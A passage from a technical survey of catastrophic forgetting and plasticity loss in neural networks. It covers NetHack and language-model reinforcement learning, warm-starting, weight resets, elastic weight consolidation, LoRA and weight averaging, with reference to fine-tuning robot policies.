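The collapse under plain fine-tuning also doesn't fit the theory of far states very well. The base policy scored over 5,000 points while mostly staying on the first level. The fine-tuned policy also stayed there but scored only 647, so it probably lost much of its skill on a level it visited constantly. Some first-level situations may count as far in another sense, such as running out of food after thousands of turns. The researchers also kept a small reward for unpredictable actions in plain fine-tuning but switched it off in the runs with retention methods, and this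 reward could have made a good policy worse. The tests from saved games do show a rapid loss of skill on level 4, so the far-state effect seems real, but it is hard to tell how much of the collapse it explains.

Even without forgetting, a cloned policy may respond badly to reinforcement learning. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) points out that a clone may hardly ever try some of the expert's actions. If it picks a good action a hundred times less often than the expert does, it needs about a hundred times as many attempts to discover that the action works. Retention losses don't fix this, since the base policy also rarely tries those actions.

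Reinforcement learning after cloning doesn't always cause a collapse either. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to play NetHack by choosing among 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring or fighting. One of them scored 626 points after training to copy a stronger model's games, and 1,016 after subsequent reinforcement learning. The comparison with the 2024 experiment is loose, because that run lasted only 264 updates and the ready-made skills are fixed code that can't decay.

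### Where NetHack stands now

A score of 10,588 was a record for neural networks in 2024, but the policy was still far from winning the game, and its average dungeon level was below 3. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, score is a poor measure of progress because an agent can collect points by staying on the easy levels and killing the monsters that keep appearing, while good human players often avoid fights.

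In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025), a policy that switches between sub-policies set a new record on the benchmark's score task after training for 30 billion time steps. The paper doesn't compare it with the kickstarted policy.

The language model GPT-6 Astra has since won the game. It did so on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt, using software it had written to read the screen and send commands. Kenny (2026), who set up the attempt and describes it in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes it was the first win by a language model. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that the software-testing company Antithesis has also won.

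Some language models can also improve at NetHack without changing their weights. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 revised its own notes and tools between games, and its average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000 over 40 rounds. Five other models improved modestly, stayed level or declined. Gradient updates can't interfere with each other when the weights are frozen, but a bad revision can still do harm. In the board game Go, Claude Opus 5 lost much of its progress in the final round because of a mistake in a tool it had made.

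### The same effect in language models

Language models can lose skills in a similar way even when the training problems never change. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each problem several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none scores above the average, and the problem contributes no gradient. The set of problems that contribute therefore changes as the model changes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this shifting selection causes forgetting.

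In one experiment, researchers saved the above-average answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning of fresh copies of the base models. They trained one copy on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. They measured forgetting by subtracting the model's current success rate on each problem from its best rate so far, then averaging the differences. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. For a Llama model trained on programming, forgetting was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. Only the order differed, so it must have caused the extra forgetting. However, the models trained in the original order learned more along the way, and in two of the six cases they finished ahead.

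Shen and colleagues then added stored successes to reinforcement learning itself, which reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. In the largest model, which has 8 billion weights, it cut forgetting on maths problems from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. Even without the stored successes, reinforcement learning left every model better than it started, so the forgetting was much milder than in NetHack.

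They also tried a KL penalty towards the base model, measured on the new model's own answers. This resembles kickstarting with the KL divergence reversed, and it has a similar weakness, because it can preserve only what the base model could already do. The penalty worked fairly well for programming, where the base model could solve nearly every problem within 64 tries, but on maths it allowed more forgetting than replaying stored successes did.

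In the remaining setting, puzzles in which letters stand for digits, the model stopped improving within about 150 rounds of training. It had forgotten how to solve some of the problems and no longer produced any correct answers to them, so they stopped contributing gradients. The share of training problems that contributed gradients soon fell to zero. The model could still learn when its training included stored successes. It recovered some of the forgotten solutions and reached 58.6% accuracy, compared with 31.8% without the stored successes.

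## Loss of the ability to learn later tasks

The puzzle-solving model stopped improving only because it had run out of useful data. When a network loses plasticity, the data are adequate, but training lowers the loss more slowly than before, or hardly at all.

Researchers usually measure plasticity, the network's ability to learn later tasks, by saving its weights at intervals and training a copy of each saved version on a held-out task for a fixed number of updates. They discard each copy afterward, so the main network never trains on the held-out task and every copy starts without previous training on it. If later copies make less progress, plasticity has fallen. The measurement doesn't use scores on old tasks, but forgetting can still affect it, because a network that has lost a related skill can no longer use that skill to learn the held-out task.

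Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, note that researchers use "plasticity" to mean either the ability to fit new training data or the ability to generalise from it. A decline in the ability to generalise looks like ordinary overfitting. One can tell them apart by training another network on the same data from different starting weights. If that network generalises better, the data can't be the only cause of the first network's poor generalisation.

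### Warm-starting

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared image classifiers trained from random weights with classifiers that continued from already trained weights, which is called warm-starting. An 18-layer network trained on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then on the whole collection classified 74.4% of held-out images correctly. A new network trained on the whole collection from random weights classified 78.0% correctly. The gap was wider with 100 classes (35.0% against 41.4%) and almost zero on photographs of house numbers. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy from warm-starting on any dataset.

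Both halves came from the same dataset, so the task never changed. The damage appeared even when the first stage lasted only a few passes through the data, and it was worse when the first portion was smaller. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size eliminated the damage, but training then took about as long as it did from random weights, and the final weights were barely correlated with the starting ones.

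Ash and Adams suspect that the cause is an imbalance between gradients. A warm-started network already fits the old images, so they produce much smaller gradients than the new images do. A network that starts from random weights learns from all the images together.

However, warm-starting often worked better than starting from random weights when the second dataset was small. When a network was trained on one collection of images and then on varying fractions of another, random weights often became the better starting point as the amount of new data increased. An engineer with 50 recordings of a drawer therefore has little reason to start from random weights, but this experiment doesn't settle whether they should start from the base policy or from the latest fine-tuned one.

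### Too many updates on the first data

The closest test of Julian and colleagues' claim that overfitting harms later adaptation was in simulation. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to run, using an off-policy method that normally makes one update per time step. In one version, they paused after the first 100 time steps, made 100,000 updates on the data from those steps alone, then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million more time steps.

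An agent that performs badly also collects poor data, which alone could explain the failure. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues trained another agent with nine updates per time step, and it also performed badly. They then gave all its stored data to a newly initialised agent, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it. They call the problem overfitting to early experience, but its effect on later training is a loss of plasticity.

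Part of the problem may be specific to learned value estimates. The network's own estimates help set its training targets, so bad estimates can sustain themselves. In one run, an agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts and still learned nothing from those successes. In another, the estimates grew far too large and stayed that way for hundreds of thousands of time steps. Behaviour cloning has fixed targets, so it may tolerate many early updates better. The robot's network also started from random weights, whereas Julian and colleagues' grasping policies had extensive pretraining, and half of their training data still came from old grasps.

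### Long sequences of tasks

The most thorough demonstrations use far more tasks than a kitchen robot is likely to be taught. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built a sequence of tasks from ImageNet, each requiring the network to distinguish two classes of object, such as cats and houses. Each task has 1,200 training images, and the network makes 250 passes through them, for a total of 3,000 updates. Later tasks are no harder on average than earlier ones, so a steady decline in accuracy suggests that the network is becoming less able to learn.

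The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, after about six million updates, they did little better than a linear model, and at some learning rates they did worse. The learning rate also affected how soon the decline began. At some settings, accuracy was good on the first two tasks but much lower on later ones.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to classify five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train it on all the old classes. For comparison, they trained a new network from random weights at every stage. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes the continuing network began to fall behind, and by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

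The same study also found this decline in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million time steps. Trained with PPO, the standard method, it did well until the first change and then got progressively worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about three million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million, it failed in every episode. A policy's behaviour changes the data it trains on, so the task can shift even in a constant environment.

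### What changes inside the network

One proposed cause is that units become inactive. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and its incoming weights get no gradient, so training on those examples can't reactivate it. Dohare and colleagues found many more inactive units as plasticity fell, and replacing little-used units prevented the decline. But inactive units can't be the only cause. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports that a model with 12 million weights kept losing plasticity after its share of inactive units had stopped rising.

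Growing weights could also slow learning. If a normalisation step follows a layer, doubling all the layer's weights leaves the output unchanged, but an update of a given size has about half the effect. A penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) kept the ImageNet networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It helped the ant too, although the weights became so small that the policy couldn't commit to good behaviour. But the penalty didn't change how quickly a small network lost plasticity when Liu and Mou trained it on randomly labelled digits. Two of the language models are also counterexamples. The 106-million-weight model's average weight shrank for a dozen cycles of training as it lost plasticity, while the 53-million-weight model improved at the held-out task as its weights grew.

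A third explanation is that the features become redundant. If two units always produce the same output, the layers above gain nothing from having both. The rank of the features is the number of independent directions they span, and it fell along with plasticity in the image classifiers and the ant. However, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that a network whose features have high rank can still be unable to learn. In a version of their example with 100 inputs, the features span 98 directions but are all zero on the last two inputs. The target is 1 on one of those two, −1 on the other and 0 everywhere else. The output weights start at zero, so the network is already right on the first 98 inputs, and it has no features it can use to learn the other two. Every gradient is zero, so training makes no progress.

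The loss may also stop curving in most directions, which reduces the rank of the curvature matrix H. In a direction with neither slope nor curvature, a small change to the weights barely changes the loss, so fewer directions remain for learning. Where curvature is too high, an update of ordinary size may overshoot. Both problems can occur together when the loss curves sharply in a few directions and is flat in many others.

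Wang and colleagues tested how well such measures predict learning. They saved versions of small networks throughout two long training sequences, then used each measure to predict which of two versions would remove a larger fraction of the loss on a new task. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each measure ranked correctly for a single update. Guessing would score 50%, and ties count as errors.

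| Measure | Regression with slowly changing inputs | Digits with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active units | 67 | 35 |
| Effective rank of the features | 70 | 86 |
| Rank of the curvature | 73 | 82 |
| Optimisation readiness | 99 | 91 |

Optimisation readiness, their own measure, divides the squared length of the new task's gradient by the loss, then multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the gradient varies more between batches. Its high score is somewhat expected, because it uses the new task's labels and comes close to measuring the first update directly. It still ranked most pairs correctly for 100 updates. It is useful for checking a policy on a particular task, but it doesn't explain what went wrong.

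The optimiser's memory is easier to test because researchers can erase it. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. If gradients were tiny just before the task changed, the first gradients from the new task can cause oversized updates. Specially tuned settings for Adam made the ant's decline less severe but didn't stop it. Nikishin and colleagues found that resetting the optimiser had almost no effect, because its averages update quickly. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset it before every task and still saw a decline. Stale averages may make the decline worse in some settings, but most of the decline in these experiments must come from the weights.

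### A weaker signal from the output layer

Ren and colleagues trace part of the loss to the readout W, which turns the last hidden state into token scores. In training, the signal travels in the opposite direction, and the layers below receive the token force g only after multiplication by the transpose of W. The fraction that gets through on a task D is

$$R_D = \text{average of } \frac{\lVert W^\top g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

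Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the rows of W for the tokens "A" and "To" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A force of (−0.8, 0.8) reaches the lower layers as (−0.8, 0.8), so R is 1. If later training changes the second row to (0.9, 0.1), nearly matching the first, the same force reaches the lower layers as (−0.08, 0.08), and R is 0.01. The lower layers then get a much weaker signal for learning to tell "A" from "To", so more of the learning must happen in the readout, which could make the problem worse.

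To test this, they trained language models on about 100 million tokens from PubMed, a database of medical papers. As training went on, R fell for mathematics, programming and general questions, and later versions of the models learned these tasks more slowly. Neither change occurred for PubMed text. Restoring the original readout before training on the new task substantially improved the loss on held-out examples, and restoring the last four layers as well helped only a little more. Across models, tasks and stages of training, larger falls in R were associated with larger benefits from restoring the readout (rank correlation 0.83).

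The reset shows that changes in the readout partly caused the slower learning, but not that a weaker signal was the reason. The original models could already do some mathematics and programming, and the old readout may have restored access to those abilities, which would make part of the effect ordinary forgetting. Optimisers such as Adam also enlarge small gradients, so a uniformly weaker signal doesn't necessarily slow learning. Ren and colleagues present the reset as a diagnostic rather than a remedy, since it could discard what the readout had learned from PubMed.

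### Language models and eight languages

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose a probe that their models were less likely to have learned already. They trained language models of eight sizes, from 5 to 314 million weights (excluding vocabulary embeddings), on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. They trained on each language for 5 billion tokens, or 9,537 updates, then repeated the cycle. Some models went through as many as 48 cycles.

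After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which belongs to a different language family from the other eight, and then discarded the copy. They measured the loss on held-out Vietnamese text every 95 updates and calculated the area under the loss curve. A smaller area means faster learning. They report the percentage change in this area from its value after the same model's first cycle.

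All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, but the larger ones first got better. The 5- and 12-million-weight models declined from the first cycle onward, while the 83-million-weight model improved until the seventh. The largest reduced its area by more than 1.5% before its decline began. To date the onset more precisely, the researchers also tested within cycles, but only after Chinese and German, which helped with Vietnamese about as much as Russian did. English helped more and Japanese less, and those differences often hid the decline. They smoothed each curve, took its lowest point as the onset, and fitted

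$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where T is the number of language blocks before the onset and P is the number of weights. Doubling the size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.77. For the largest model, the formula gives about 138 blocks, or 17 cycles. For a billion weights, it gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion weights about 9 trillion. Because the delay grows more slowly than the model, the number of tokens per weight before the onset falls from about 1,800 to about 1,300 between those last two sizes.

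The formula is based on only eight models, two of which fit it poorly. The curve also reaches its lowest point after plasticity starts to fall, because knowledge of other languages helps with Vietnamese, and the curve keeps improving as long as that help grows faster than plasticity declines. If larger models keep gaining useful knowledge for longer, their onset will look later even if their plasticity falls at the same rate. The effect is also small, at most a few percent around the onset, unlike the collapse in the walking ant's performance.

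Evidence from larger models roughly agrees with the formula. According to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), versions of the 1-billion-weight model OLMo-1B pretrained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens did worse after fine-tuning than versions pretrained on fewer. This happened both when the fine-tuning taught them to follow instructions and when it added images. The 7-billion-weight version showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Some of the tests covered reasoning and general questions that the fine-tuning didn't target, so a low score on them could mean that the model forgot more during fine-tuning, not that it learned less.

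### Abrupt and gradual change

OLMo's pretraining had no sudden changes of task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues likewise trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, and all three still lost plasticity. The 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on the languages in turn. Plasticity can therefore be lost without abrupt changes of task, but such changes may speed up the loss.

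They matter much more in the tasks Liu and Mou used. In one, a network had to memorise random labels for images of digits, with new labels for every task. When the labels changed abruptly, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. The researchers then changed the labels gradually, fading the old ones into equal probabilities for every class and from there into the new ones. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect with steps of 2%, but steps of 50% helped much less.

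Labels can't be blended this way when two tasks have different inputs, so they also tested replacing old examples with new ones a few at a time. On a letter cipher whose key changed with every task, a small language model's performance on new text dropped significantly after 12 abrupt changes. Gradual replacement prevented the drop. They argue that a small change in the task moves the minimum of the loss only slightly, so training can keep the weights near it. After a large change, the weights may settle in a much worse minimum. They prove this only for losses that are bowl-shaped around the minimum and changed by small transformations.

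For the kitchen robot, this would mean mixing mug recordings into the drawer training and slowly reducing their share to zero. The mug recordings would probably also reduce forgetting, but that benefit might not last after training stops using them.

### Resets and their cost in old skills

The simplest remedy is to reinitialise some of the weights. Nikishin and colleagues reset the last layers of their agents at regular intervals, or the whole network when it was small, and kept all the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the typical score from 501 to 656 for one method and from 569 to 762 for another. Performance dropped after each reset, but the agents usually recovered within a few thousand time steps by training on the stored data. Deleting that data as well made performance much worse.

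Resetting weights loses more when the policy is pretrained, because its owner often has neither the pretraining data nor the means to repeat the training. Resetting only the last layers can still cause the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described and the slow adaptation in Julian and colleagues' simulation.

Shrink-and-perturb is gentler. Before each new round of training, Ash and Adams multiply every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and add a little noise:

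$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \text{noise}$$

In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms or normalisation, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies every output by $\lambda^L$. If λ is 0.6 and the network has five layers, the outputs fall to 8% of their old size. A classifier's top choice stays the same but its confidence drops, so the old examples produce larger gradients again. When new images arrived in batches of 1,000, a network treated this way matched the accuracy of one retrained from random weights each time and trained much faster.

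The shrinking is harmless only when the network's output is used to choose the highest score. If such a network instead output the distance to move a gripper, the arm would move only 8% as far. Normalisation inside the network can compensate for some of the shrinking, but a robot policy may not work immediately after this treatment.

Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which replaces only the units that contribute least. A unit's contribution is a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, the method gives the unit with the lowest contribution random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the output. It doesn't replace new units for a while, so they have time to become useful. In the last layer of the 100-class network, it replaced about one of 512 units every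 200 updates. Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment.

The method could still erase old skills. Its running average of a unit's usefulness mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, so a unit that responds only to mugs would soon look useless during drawer training. The 100-class experiment couldn't show this problem because the old classes stayed in the training data.

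*FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared these remedies and a new method, which replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one that stretches its inputs equally in every direction. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 4 and another by 0.25 becomes one that leaves both lengths unchanged. In image classification, full resets caused sharp drops in accuracy, the new method caused little or no drop, and methods that replace single units did poorly overall. In a language model with 100 million weights, a full reset before a second stage of pretraining gave worse results than continuing without one, even though the model had already lost some plasticity. Shrink-and-perturb did better than continuing unchanged, and the new method did better still. But every method had access to past data, so the experiments did not measure how much skill each would destroy without it.

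### Whether a few small fine-tunings are enough

Dohare and colleagues write that plasticity loss "may not occur at all for small numbers of tasks". Most of the evidence supports this claim, but the amount of training before the loss appears varies greatly.

| Experiment | Training before the loss appeared |
|---|---|
| Image classifier, warm start (Ash and Adams) | A few passes over half the data |
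| Four-legged robot (Nikishin and colleagues) | 100,000 updates on 100 time steps |
| Image classifier, five new classes at a time (Dohare and colleagues) | 8 rounds, about 180,000 updates |
| Letter cipher, abrupt changes (Liu and Mou) | About 12 tasks |
| Language model, 83 million weights (Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues) | 56 language blocks, about 530,000 updates |

Ten rounds of fine-tuning at 20,000 updates each would total 200,000 updates, which is within this range. But the networks in the table all had much less pretraining than a modern policy, or none, and all but the last two rows compare them with networks that started from random weights. The direct evidence from fine-tuned robot policies is more reassuring. Julian and colleagues' grasping policy still learned well in its fifth round, and Zhu and colleagues' VLA generally did better on new tasks after earlier rounds than the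 single-task policies did. In both experiments, though, useful experience from earlier rounds could have offset a mild loss of the ability to learn.

The number of rounds therefore probably matters less than the training settings used in each. A few moderate rounds are unlikely to do serious harm, but one or two rounds with a high learning rate or thousands of updates per recording might. The base policy may also have lost some plasticity before fine-tuning, as the OLMo results suggest. The continual-learning penalty would not measure that loss, because single-step fine-tuning starts from the same base policy.

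An engineer can check for reduced plasticity without running the robot by fine-tuning copies of the base policy and the latest policy on the same recordings of an unrelated task, with the same settings and a newly reset optimiser. If the latest policy's training loss falls by a clearly smaller fraction over the same number of updates, and repeated runs agree, earlier rounds of fine-tuning have probably reduced its plasticity. If both policies fit the recordings equally well, a few robot trials can show whether the latest policy generalises worse.

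## Limiting how far the weights move

Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights protects old skills but may leave the policy too little freedom to learn the new task. Resetting weights, by contrast, can erase old skills, though it makes later tasks easier to learn.

### Elastic weight consolidation

An engineer who still has the mug recordings can train on mugs and drawers together. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) for cases where the old data are no longer available. EWC replaces the loss on the old data with an approximation that the engineer computes before discarding them.

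The approximation is the second-order formula, ½dᵀHd, where d is the displacement from θ*, the weights after training on mugs. EWC replaces H with the Fisher information F, which is easier to compute and close to H if the policy fits the old data well. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, with one entry per weight:

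$$F_i = \text{average of } \left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

The average runs over old inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the policy. Fine-tuning on drawers then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_\text{new}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The penalty pulls each weight back towards its value in θ*, more strongly where the old task is more sensitive to that weight, and λ scales the pull on all the weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. They use the posterior over the weights given the old data as the prior for the new task, and approximate it with a Gaussian centred on θ*.

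Suppose a policy has two weights with F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0.01, and the new task requires their sum to rise by 1. The new loss is half the square of the remaining shortfall. The table compares training without a penalty, with an equal penalty on both weights (as if both had F = 1), and with EWC, using λ = 1.

| | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | Error left on new task | Increase in old loss |
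|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Equal penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| EWC | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

EWC puts nearly all of the change in the weight that hardly matters to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network that learned to classify digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly, while EWC let it learn many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors.

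They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. An agent could earn up to 1 point per game, for human-level play. The total score stayed below 1 without EWC. Agents trained with EWC learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks. These agents also used other additions, including a few weights reserved for each game.

### Where the approximation fails

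The diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. In the earlier two-weight example, the old task depends only on the sum of the weights, so a policy can move from (1, 1) to (2, 0) and learn the new task without forgetting the old one. EWC penalises the two changes separately, even though they cancel out. With λ = 1, training ends at (1.5, 1), with an error of 0.5 on both tasks, and no value of λ makes the second weight move. The full matrix would give a penalty of ½λ(d₁ + d₂)², and training would reach (2, 0).

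A compromise is to approximate the interactions between weights in the same layer and ignore those between layers. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) did this in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their method kept accuracy above 90% over 50 shuffled-pixel tasks and substantially outperformed related methods.

The approximation also describes the old loss only near θ*. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it by adding noise to the weights of a network trained to play a game. Noise that mostly avoided the weights with high Fisher values did less harm than equal noise on all weights, so the values do help identify the important weights. But noise confined to changes that should not have affected the output at all did as much harm as the noise that avoided high values, so some weights that EWC leaves free evidently matter.

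Both errors are likely to grow over a long sequence, as the weights move further from where the engineer measured the early tasks. The penalties also add up. Suppose the new task needs to move one weight by 1, and its loss has a curvature of 1. With a penalty of λF = 0.1, the weight stops 9% short. If ten earlier tasks each contribute 0.1, it stops 50% short. A policy can therefore become steadily worse at learning new tasks even if its underlying plasticity is intact.

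Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a separate penalty for each task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) shows that this counts the first task twice from the third task on, because the first task's penalty has already influenced the weights on which the second task's penalty is centred. Huszár's correction uses a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all the earlier tasks added together. This removes the double-counting and keeps storage constant, but the penalty for moving the weights still grows with every task.

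Implementations of EWC also differ in how they compute F, and many use the "empirical" Fisher, which is calculated from the recorded answers instead of outputs drawn from the policy. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared the options on a sequence of five image tasks with a separate output layer for each. Average accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, 84.9% with the exact Fisher, and 84.6% with the exact Fisher computed on only 500 old examples. A popular shortcut squares the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient. On an easier set of tasks, it matched the exact version only when λ was orders of magnitude larger, so a λ copied from a paper that computes F differently may be useless.

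The empirical Fisher also gives the least protection to what the policy does best. With two possible answers, an example's contribution is proportional to the square of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer. An example at 99% counts 1/1,600 as much as one at 60%, if the two are otherwise alike. With the exact Fisher, the ratio is about 1/24. Later training can still destroy a skill that the policy performs with 99% confidence. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) removes this weighting by dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the output. This raised accuracy on a set of image tasks by 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.1. It also did better than the method in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026), which reverses the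 sign of the network's output scores when computing F.

### LoRA

LoRA restricts the form of the change instead of penalising its size. With a frozen weight matrix W₀ and a trained low-rank correction BA, the layer uses

$$W = W_0 + \gamma BA$$

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. At rank 16, the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable entries, 0.8% as many as the matrix itself. B starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the base policy. Nothing in the formula keeps BA small, however. Even at rank 1, training can move the weights a long way in one direction, and if the old skills are sensitive to that direction, the policy will lose them.

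Biderman, Portes and colleagues made the standard early comparison in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using either raw text or questions with answers. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and for full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, and measured forgetting with multiple-choice questions on common sense and school science. The table gives percentages correct, with LoRA at rank 256 except where marked. The two scores for a method can come from different points in training.

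| Training data | New task: full | New task: LoRA | Old skills: full | Old skills: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Maths, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Maths, questions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

LoRA kept clearly more of the old skills than full fine-tuning when the model was fine-tuned on code, but hardly more when it was fine-tuned on maths, where Biderman and colleagues judge that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off. A lower rank generally meant less forgetting but also less learning. At rank 16, for instance, the model scored 35.8% on code after four passes through the questions.

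More recent results suggest that LoRA mostly doesn't learn less than full fine-tuning on small datasets. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked solutions, provided it was applied to all the layers and used about ten times the learning rate. It fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, and in some cases when the batches were large. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. These experiments did not measure forgetting.

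Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both learned the new task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. They attribute the forgetting to "intruder dimensions". A weight matrix amplifies some directions more than others. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the strongest of these slightly, while LoRA tends to add strong new directions, the intruders, that are unlike any in the original matrix. In one model trained on maths, weakening the strongest intruder in each matrix by 70% removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%.

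*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found substantial forgetting with plain LoRA. Adding a diagonal curvature penalty like EWC's recovered about 4 percentage points, but stronger penalties reduced or slowed learning. LoRA's protection was also limited in Guo and colleagues' safety tests, where it largely preserved a model's refusals after training on 100 harmless examples but not after 5,000.

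### Merging one LoRA update after another

An engineer who fine-tunes repeatedly with LoRA can merge the adapter's update, BA, into the weights after each task and start a new adapter for the next. The rank limit then applies only to each round's change, so six rank-8 updates can add up to a rank-48 change. Nothing in this procedure keeps the updates from interfering with one another.

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on six language tasks in sequence. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but performance on earlier tasks then fell much faster with LoRA at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. LoRA added intruder dimensions with each task, while full fine-tuning added almost none. The researchers retrained each task's output layer before testing, so the forgetting must have occurred in the layers below. The result may not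 carry over to large robot policies trained by other means, since Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) describe VLAs as "natural continual learners" under reinforcement learning in *Simple Recipe Works*.

Another option is to train adapters separately and add them together afterwards. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), adding four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score by 10.5 points on school maths problems and by 18.3 on programming. Halving the adapters before adding them kept the scores within a standard error of the original model's, but a halved adapter may be too weak to add the skill it was trained for.

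### Averaging the base and fine-tuned weights

Instead of restricting training, an engineer can fine-tune freely and then move the weights part of the way back:

$$\theta_\text{merged} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_\text{base} + \alpha\,\theta_\text{fine-tuned}$$

If both losses are bowl-shaped and each set of weights is at the bottom of its own bowl, averaging reduces the old-task damage to α² of its full size and gives up (1 − α)² of the new-task improvement. At α = 0.5, it removes three-quarters of the damage and keeps three-quarters of the improvement. In the two-weight example, the average of (1, 1) and (2, 1) is (1.5, 1), the same point that EWC reached with λ = 1.

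Yadav and colleagues tested the method, which they call RETAIN, on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned a VLA on about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and, separately, on about 100 of putting a plate in a dish rack. They recorded all the demonstrations for a task in one setting, then tested each policy there and in three altered scenes, with changes such as new objects, backgrounds or camera angles. They used one altered scene to choose α from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and kept the other two for the final test.

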